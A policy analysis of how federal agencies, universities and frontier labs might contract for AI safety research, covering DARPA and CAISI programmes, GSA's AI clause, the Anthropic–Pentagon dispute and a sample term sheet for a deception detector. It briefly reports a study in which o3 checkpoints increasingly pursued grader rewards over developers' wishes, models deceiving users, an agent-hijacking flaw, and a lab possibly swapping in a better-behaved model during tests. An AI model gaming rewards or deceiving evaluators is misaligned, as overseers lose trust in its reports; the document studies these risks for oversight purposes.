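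The participants include institutions with a lot to lose from weaker patent rights, such as MIT and Harvard. Harvard is participating even though the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, threatened in 2025 to take control of some of the university's patents. But joining the forum doesn't oblige a university to apply, and the one-abstract limit lets it enter a single project without changing its patent policy elsewhere.

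DARPA warned that it would share responses to the June request with representatives of frontier companies once they joined the forum, and told universities to leave out confidential information. Describing an unpatented method to company staff who have no duty of secrecy could count as publishing it, so a team that wants a patent should file a provisional application before pitching the idea.

Lead researchers and co-leads must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can take part, even as technical leads, but they need approval before the pitch stage. These rules are strict given that anyone in the world could download the finished code under an open licence. They make more sense for a team that handles operational data or unreleased models than for one that only writes public software. They may hinder university AI groups, many of which depend on researchers from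 abroad.

### Terms that are not public

Important parts of the arrangement remained unpublished in late November 2026:

- **The opportunity notice.** Riverside Research sends it to forum members. When applicants asked whether they had to share the cost of a project, the public answer referred them to section 8.7 of the notice, on evaluation criteria, without saying what it requires.
- **The university subcontract.** Outsiders can't check its list of deliverables, its patent terms or whether a team needs permission to publish. The work must qualify as fundamental research, but the subcontract could still require the team to give notice before it publishes.
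- **The companies and their terms.** Eight companies attended the January workshop, but the partners have not said which companies have joined the forum. They have also not published the conditions attached to the model credits, or said whether the companies donate the credits or the government pays for them.
- **The first awards.** The first cycle had closed by late August, according to GovSignals, but no winners had appeared on the forum's public pages three months later.

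The conditions on model credits could matter as much as the open-source licence. If a lab's usual terms of service forbid training other models on its model's answers, a university might be unable to train and release a detector based on those answers. The programme deals with data use agreements during the pitch and proposal stage, after a team has designed its project. A team whose method depends on one lab's model should therefore ask for that lab's terms before writing its abstract.

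## Whether frontier labs would accept the terms

Frontier labs already sell their models to federal agencies and let government staff test them, but they guard their weights closely. Whether a lab would accept the terms of a safety research agreement therefore depends on which of four things the government wants:

- To use a model as a service, while the lab or a cloud provider runs it.
- To test a model, perhaps including unreleased versions or versions without their usual safeguards.
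- To have rights in new research results, such as the code of a deception detector.
- To receive the weights.

### Using a model as a service

Labs readily agree to sell access to their models. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 GSA announced a deal giving every federal agency 40% off Anthropic's Claude models, with no minimum purchase. Anthropic had previously charged agencies $1 per user. OpenAI had agreed to a similar usage-based deal a month earlier, and Google was offering Gemini for $0.47 per agency. An agency that buys access this way can use the model but does not receive a copy of it. At those introductory prices, the labs were clearly seeking long-term government business more than immediate income.

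In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department signed prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for military and office work. These were other transaction agreements, so the IP terms were negotiable. The department committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing, according to its notice of the award. Anthropic's agreement was for two years, according to Built In, and Anthropic said it would build prototypes fine-tuned on the department's data.

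The department has not published the data rights terms of these agreements, so outsiders can't tell who owns the fine-tuned prototypes or whether the government may show them to another company. The agreements show that all four labs are willing to sign an other transaction with the military, but not that any of the labs would accept the data terms in DARPA's research template.

### Who decides what the model is used for

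More is public about permitted uses, because Anthropic and the Defense Department went to court after failing to agree on them. According to SiliconANGLE, the department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, but objected to Anthropic's ban on using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted wording that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and the talks collapsed in late February 2026.

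The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using Claude. Anthropic said the government's actions put hundreds of millions of dollars of near-term revenue at risk, Tom's Hardware reported. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), a federal judge blocked the designation in August 2026, but Anthropic was still fighting another designation, made under a different statute, in a separate case. A university with defence money should check the current status of the designations before it builds a project around Claude.

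The reported dispute was about uses of the model, not ownership or delivery of the weights. A similar dispute could arise over research agreements, because government purpose rights have no exceptions for particular uses, such as building weapons. A lab that gave the government these rights in a fine-tuned model would be granting much the same freedom that Anthropic refused to grant over Claude. Rights in a deception detector are less sensitive, since the detector does little without a model to monitor.

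OpenAI accepted the broader wording but kept practical control. Its published account of the agreement quotes a term that lets the department use its system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law and established safety and oversight protocols. The models run only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI operates and can update. OpenAI also says it will not supply models without safety training or put its models on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as those on a drone. This is the company's description of a contract it wanted to defend, but it shows that a lab may accept broader licence wording if it continues to run the model.

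Anthropic had less technical control over the copy of Claude that the military used. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, testified that this copy ran on a system cut off from outside networks. Anthropic could not reach it remotely, switch it off or update it without the department's knowledge and action. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Anthropic had no technical means of preventing a use it had forbidden, so it had to rely on the contract, which may help explain why the contract's wording mattered so much to it.

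### GSA's AI clause

GSA's new clause for buying AI services began with a similar demand. In its March 2026 draft, GSA proposed that companies keep their base models but grant the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The system could not refuse requests on the basis of the company's own discretionary policies. The licence covered use through agreed methods of access and did not require the company to hand over the weights, change them or retrain the model.

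Under the March draft, a lab would have kept its most valuable property but lost much of its say over how the government used it. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that GSA dropped both the broad licence and the ban on refusals in June. The new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and only the commercially available features needed to fulfil it. The June draft was less flexible in one respect, because any change to it needed the contracting officer's written authorisation, whereas the March draft let the two sides revise the IP paragraph for a particular order.

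PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence and the protection for companies' IP, but wanted GSA to narrow the government's ownership of data and IP further. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA received more than 75 comments. Other companies focused on who would have to comply. Nvidia warned that the clause would shut out open-weight models, because their publishers may have no relationship with the government and could not meet the clause's obligations. Palantir, which builds products on other companies' models, objected to being responsible for models it doesn't control and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Microsoft also raised concerns about third-party and open models. These comments are only indirect evidence about frontier labs, since Palantir mainly sells platforms and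 Nvidia mainly sells chips.

GSA adopted part of Nvidia's argument in the final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. Will reports that a subcontractor must comply only if it handles government data. The government may run automated tests of a model for safety, bias and truthfulness, and may suspend use of the model at any time.

The final clause also overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A lab that wants to enforce its own usage policy should therefore check whether it conflicts with the final licence paragraph. In describing the changes, Will does not mention a return to the March licence.

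The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements in the final text but thought several provisions could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). GSA announced its expanded deal with Anthropic eight days after the clause took effect, so the clause evidently did not drive Anthropic out of the federal market.

### Access for testing

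Labs have been willing to let the government test their models, sometimes with more access than customers get. In August 2024 CAISI, then under a different name, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements also covered joint research on how to measure and reduce risks.

Both companies described the results in September 2025. OpenAI said CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic said it had given CAISI and its British counterpart access to several versions of its safeguards and to models without them. Both accounts describe successful work and come from the companies themselves, which would have had less reason to publicise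 a test that went badly.

A testing agreement of this kind avoids most of the data rights problem. If CAISI pays only its own staff and the lab receives no federal research money, the lab is not a performer, so neither the Bayh-Dole Act nor the defence data clauses apply to its model. The lab's remaining concern is that the government might disclose what it learns. A federal criminal law forbids officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request government records but exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this exemption applies at least when the owner customarily keeps the information private and the government has promised to do the same. A lab should therefore get that promise in writing.

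The government can also pressure labs that hesitate. According to Will, White House officials said in August 2026 that they would review closed models, but not open ones, for security risks. A lab that expects a review may prefer to negotiate a testing agreement in advance.

Testing is still narrower than research. An evaluator can send a model prompts to measure how often it deceives people, but the university in the example project needs to read the model's activations. Nothing in the CAISI announcements suggests that the labs agreed to allow that.

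### Rights in new research results

The labs' behaviour suggests they would accept open licences on many new safety tools. In 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a large set of interpretability models for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to test how other models behave. Neither release put the weights of a leading closed model at risk.

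A company with a government contract may have to deliver everything the contract lists, including parts it might leave out if it were publishing a tool by choice. GSA's March draft would also have required a company to get permission before reusing government-funded changes, reserve any custom model for the government's exclusive use, and treat that model as the government's confidential information.

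A lab would probably tolerate government purpose rights in a safety tool, since it could keep using and selling the tool. It would probably find exclusive government control very hard to accept. For a lab that contributes only access, an open-source licence is even better than government purpose rights.

Frontier labs are more likely to object to the government's rights in a detailed test report than to its rights in code. A lab has little need to sell detectors, so it can share their code freely. It may be more cautious about test findings because customers may care a great deal if its model deceives users twice as often as a rival's.

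### Delivery of weights

Labs sometimes let their weights leave their own computers. If Claude runs on a disconnected military system, that system must have a copy of Claude's weights. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would deploy one of its o-series reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a government nuclear weapons laboratory.

These arrangements involve secure facilities and important customers, but neither shows that the lab licensed the government to copy the weights and pass them to other contractors. A lab might store a model in a locked government facility and grant only the right to run it there. If the lab delivered the same weights under a standard defence contract, the government could have restricted rights in them, and support contractors might see them.

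Labs publish the weights of some models. OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under the Apache 2.0 licence in August 2025. Researchers can study these without asking permission, but OpenAI's strongest models remain closed.

No frontier lab is publicly known to have given the government unlimited or government purpose rights in the weights of its best model. As Crowell & Moring noted, even GSA's June draft exempted weights from disclosure. Labs are therefore likely to reject at the outset a safety project that requires delivery of a leading closed model. An agency that needs such a model should ask for a copy to be held in a secure facility for a limited period and used only for a listed set of experiments.

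### Routes that avoid data rights in weights

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is more formal than an ordinary testing agreement. Congress created CRADAs in 1986 to let federal laboratories work with companies or universities. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it may not pay its partner. NIST, which includes CAISI, can sign a CRADA.

The law on CRADAs suits secretive companies unusually well. The laboratory must not disclose trade secrets that it receives from its partner. It may keep commercially valuable results of the joint work confidential for up to five years. If a federal employee invents something, the partner can choose an exclusive licence in an agreed field. The government keeps a free licence to use the invention and, in exceptional circumstances, can require the partner to license it to others.

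NIST asked members of its AI safety consortium to sign an agreement of this type, and the consortium's founding members in 2024 included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Labs are therefore familiar with such agreements, although joining a large consortium involves much less risk than opening one model to outside researchers.

A private contract keeps the government out. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., July 2026) is a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that the system grading its work would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run more often did what the grader would reward.

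The researchers could not have done this as ordinary customers, because they needed unreleased versions of the model and a way to train them further. OpenAI could have provided both without giving Apollo a copy of the weights. OpenAI says it will not give models without safety training to the military, but it was willing to study such versions of o3 with an outside organisation. Purpose and setting appear to matter more than the type of model.

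The two organisations have not published the contract behind the study. In a private arrangement like this, the lab usually decides what access to give and may have the right to review or delay the paper. The government gets no special rights and can only read what the organisations publish.

An agency can combine the two approaches by funding researchers who sign a separate access contract with the lab. AI Forge has a version of this structure. The table compares the approaches.

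| Route | Who pays the researchers | Government's rights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreement with CAISI | CAISI pays its own staff | Whatever the agreement allows | Tests may not extend to the model's internals |
| CRADA | Each side pays for its own work | A free licence to inventions from the joint work | The laboratory can't fund a university or lab |
| Private contract | The lab, a donor or the research group | None beyond those of the public | The lab may control access and publication |
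| Federal award with a private access contract | The agency | Rights in the funded work, but not in the lab's model if the contracts exclude it | The two contracts may conflict |

For the deception detector, the last route is the most promising because it pays for the university's work and still gives the government rights in the tool. But a private access contract does not bind the agency. If the university promises the lab that activations will never leave its servers, and promises the agency all the data from the project, it will have to break one promise. Both agreements must therefore exclude the activations from the data the agency receives.

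### Reasons to refuse

A lab that accepts research money takes on risks that could cost far more than the award. Suppose a lab has annual revenue of $50 billion and the government pays it $100 million a year, the highest average possible under a two-year, $200 million agreement. That payment would be 0.2% of the lab's revenue. A $1.5 million safety project would equal about 16 minutes of revenue.

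If a mistake in that project exposed the weights or a valuable training method, a competitor could save months of work. Even a careful project needs lawyers to negotiate the terms, engineers to separate privately funded code and accountants to prove who paid for it. Managers deciding whether to approve the project might reasonably conclude that the engineers' time is better spent on other work.

Frontier labs have particular reason to fear that the government would show their work to rivals. If the government used its government purpose rights to hire another company to maintain software that works inside a frontier model, the best-qualified contractor might well be another frontier lab. All four companies in the 2025 agreements compete with one another. Nondisclosure terms would help, but a rival's engineers couldn't easily forget the ideas they had seen.

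The dispute with Anthropic also showed that a lab may refuse terms even when refusing costs it much more than a research grant is worth. Anthropic gave up a major customer over two restrictions on use. Other labs have set different limits, so Anthropic's position does not represent the whole industry's.

### Reasons to accept

Most of these objections concern terms that a lab can change or avoid. The parties to an other transaction agreement can exclude the weights, and a lab that only provides access may not need to sign the research agreement. Labs already give outside testers some of the necessary access. A detector that catches a model deceiving its users would also be useful to the lab, which has to persuade customers and regulators that its products are safe.

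A lab may value influence over the design of a test more than the money. If it helps to build the test, it can explain why some measurements are misleading, and it may prefer the result to a test that officials design without it. The government should be careful about how much influence it gives, and should not let a lab choose the prompts that officials will later use to judge its model.

Political pressure gives labs another reason to cooperate, but the Anthropic case shows its limits. Judge Rita Lin held that the government could not impose sweeping penalties based mainly on the company's criticism of it. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* notes that the ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude, and the Pentagon planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September 2026. The government can lawfully take its business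 elsewhere, but that is a serious threat only to labs that want federal customers.

Labs would probably accept a safety project that gives outsiders supervised access to a model and gives the government broad rights in a separate tool, but would probably refuse one that gives the government broad rights in the model itself. Cases in between, such as access to activations, are uncertain, and labs have published little about what they have allowed.

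### A sample term sheet

A term sheet is a short list of the main terms the parties settle before their lawyers write the full agreement. The one below is for the deception detector, and its figures are invented. DARPA funds the university through an other transaction for research, and the lab signs a separate access agreement with the university.

| Subject | Proposed term |
|---|---|
| Money | DARPA pays the university $2 million over 18 months. The lab contributes $400,000 of computing and receives no federal research money. |
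| Lab's model | The weights, all fine-tuned versions and the raw activations remain the lab's property and are not deliverables. |
| Access | The university's code runs in a closed workspace on the lab's servers. It can read and change activations in ten agreed layers of one fixed version of the model. |
| Model with the planted secret | The lab trains it at its own expense and keeps it. |
| What may leave the workspace | Code, overall results and charts, after the lab checks them against a written list of confidential details. The lab has ten working days. |
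| Deliverables | The tool's source code, a detector trained on an open-weight model and a test report. |
| Government's licence | Government purpose rights in the deliverables, with no end date. |
| Public licence | The university releases the code and the open-model detector under Apache 2.0 within 60 days of delivery. |
| Detector trained on the lab's model | It stays on the lab's servers. The lab runs it for government customers for five years without charging a licence fee. |
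| Inventions | The university owns what its researchers invent. The lab keeps the inventions on a list that it attaches before work begins. |
| Publication | The lab has 30 days to remove listed details. It can delay the description of a serious weakness for up to 90 days, but can't block the paper. |
| Government check | DARPA may send 1,000 secret prompts, which the university runs in the workspace while an official watches. |
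| End of the project | The lab keeps the activations for 12 months so that others can check the results, then deletes them. |

The most important sentence would read roughly: "No provision of this agreement, including those on later orders for data and on march-in rights, requires anyone to deliver the Lab Model or grants any licence in it." It needs to mention later orders and march-in rights because either provision in DARPA's template could otherwise be read to cover the model. The definition of "Lab Model" should include the weights, changes to the weights, merged or separate adapters, and recorded activations. The sentence should appear in both agreements and in the university's first submission to DARPA.

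Suppose the project succeeds and the Defense Department wants to monitor a different company's model in 2029. The department can take the code, hire any contractor to train a new detector and use the result without asking the first lab. But the licence for the tool gives it no rights in the first lab's model. To monitor that model, it has to buy access in the usual way, and the lab's conditions on use still apply.

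Now suppose the tests show the model deceiving users in 12% of the cases designed to elicit deception. The university sends its draft to the lab on 1 March 2028. The lab can remove a layer's width if that is on the confidential list, but not the 12% figure. The university may publish on 31 March. If the draft also contains a prompt that reliably makes the model reveal passwords, the university can still publish everything else that day, but must withhold the prompt until 30 May at the latest.

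DARPA would probably object most to paying for a detector it can't take away. The five years of free use partly address this, and the open-model version gives DARPA something it can inspect and keep. Another weakness is that the lab controls the computers that run the test. The secret prompts help with this, but the lab could still in principle substitute a better-behaved model during the test. The university could reduce this risk by recording a digital fingerprint of the weights file at the start and checking it again before the final run, provided the lab lets an independent engineer confirm which file the servers have loaded.

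Keeping a fixed version of the model available is a smaller concession than it may appear. In its March draft, GSA already asked companies to make reasonable efforts to keep the old version available to agencies for 30 days after giving them a major new one. The research project needs the old version for much longer, but only for a few users, so the lab could run it on a small number of machines.

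The lab might care more about staff time than about computing. If two engineers who each cost $500,000 a year spend half their time supporting the workspace for 18 months, the lab's contribution rises by $750,000 to $1.15 million. The university could pay for the workspace as a commercial service, like cloud computing. The access agreement should then describe the lab as a supplier and keep its engineers out of the research, so that the lab does not become a research subcontractor.
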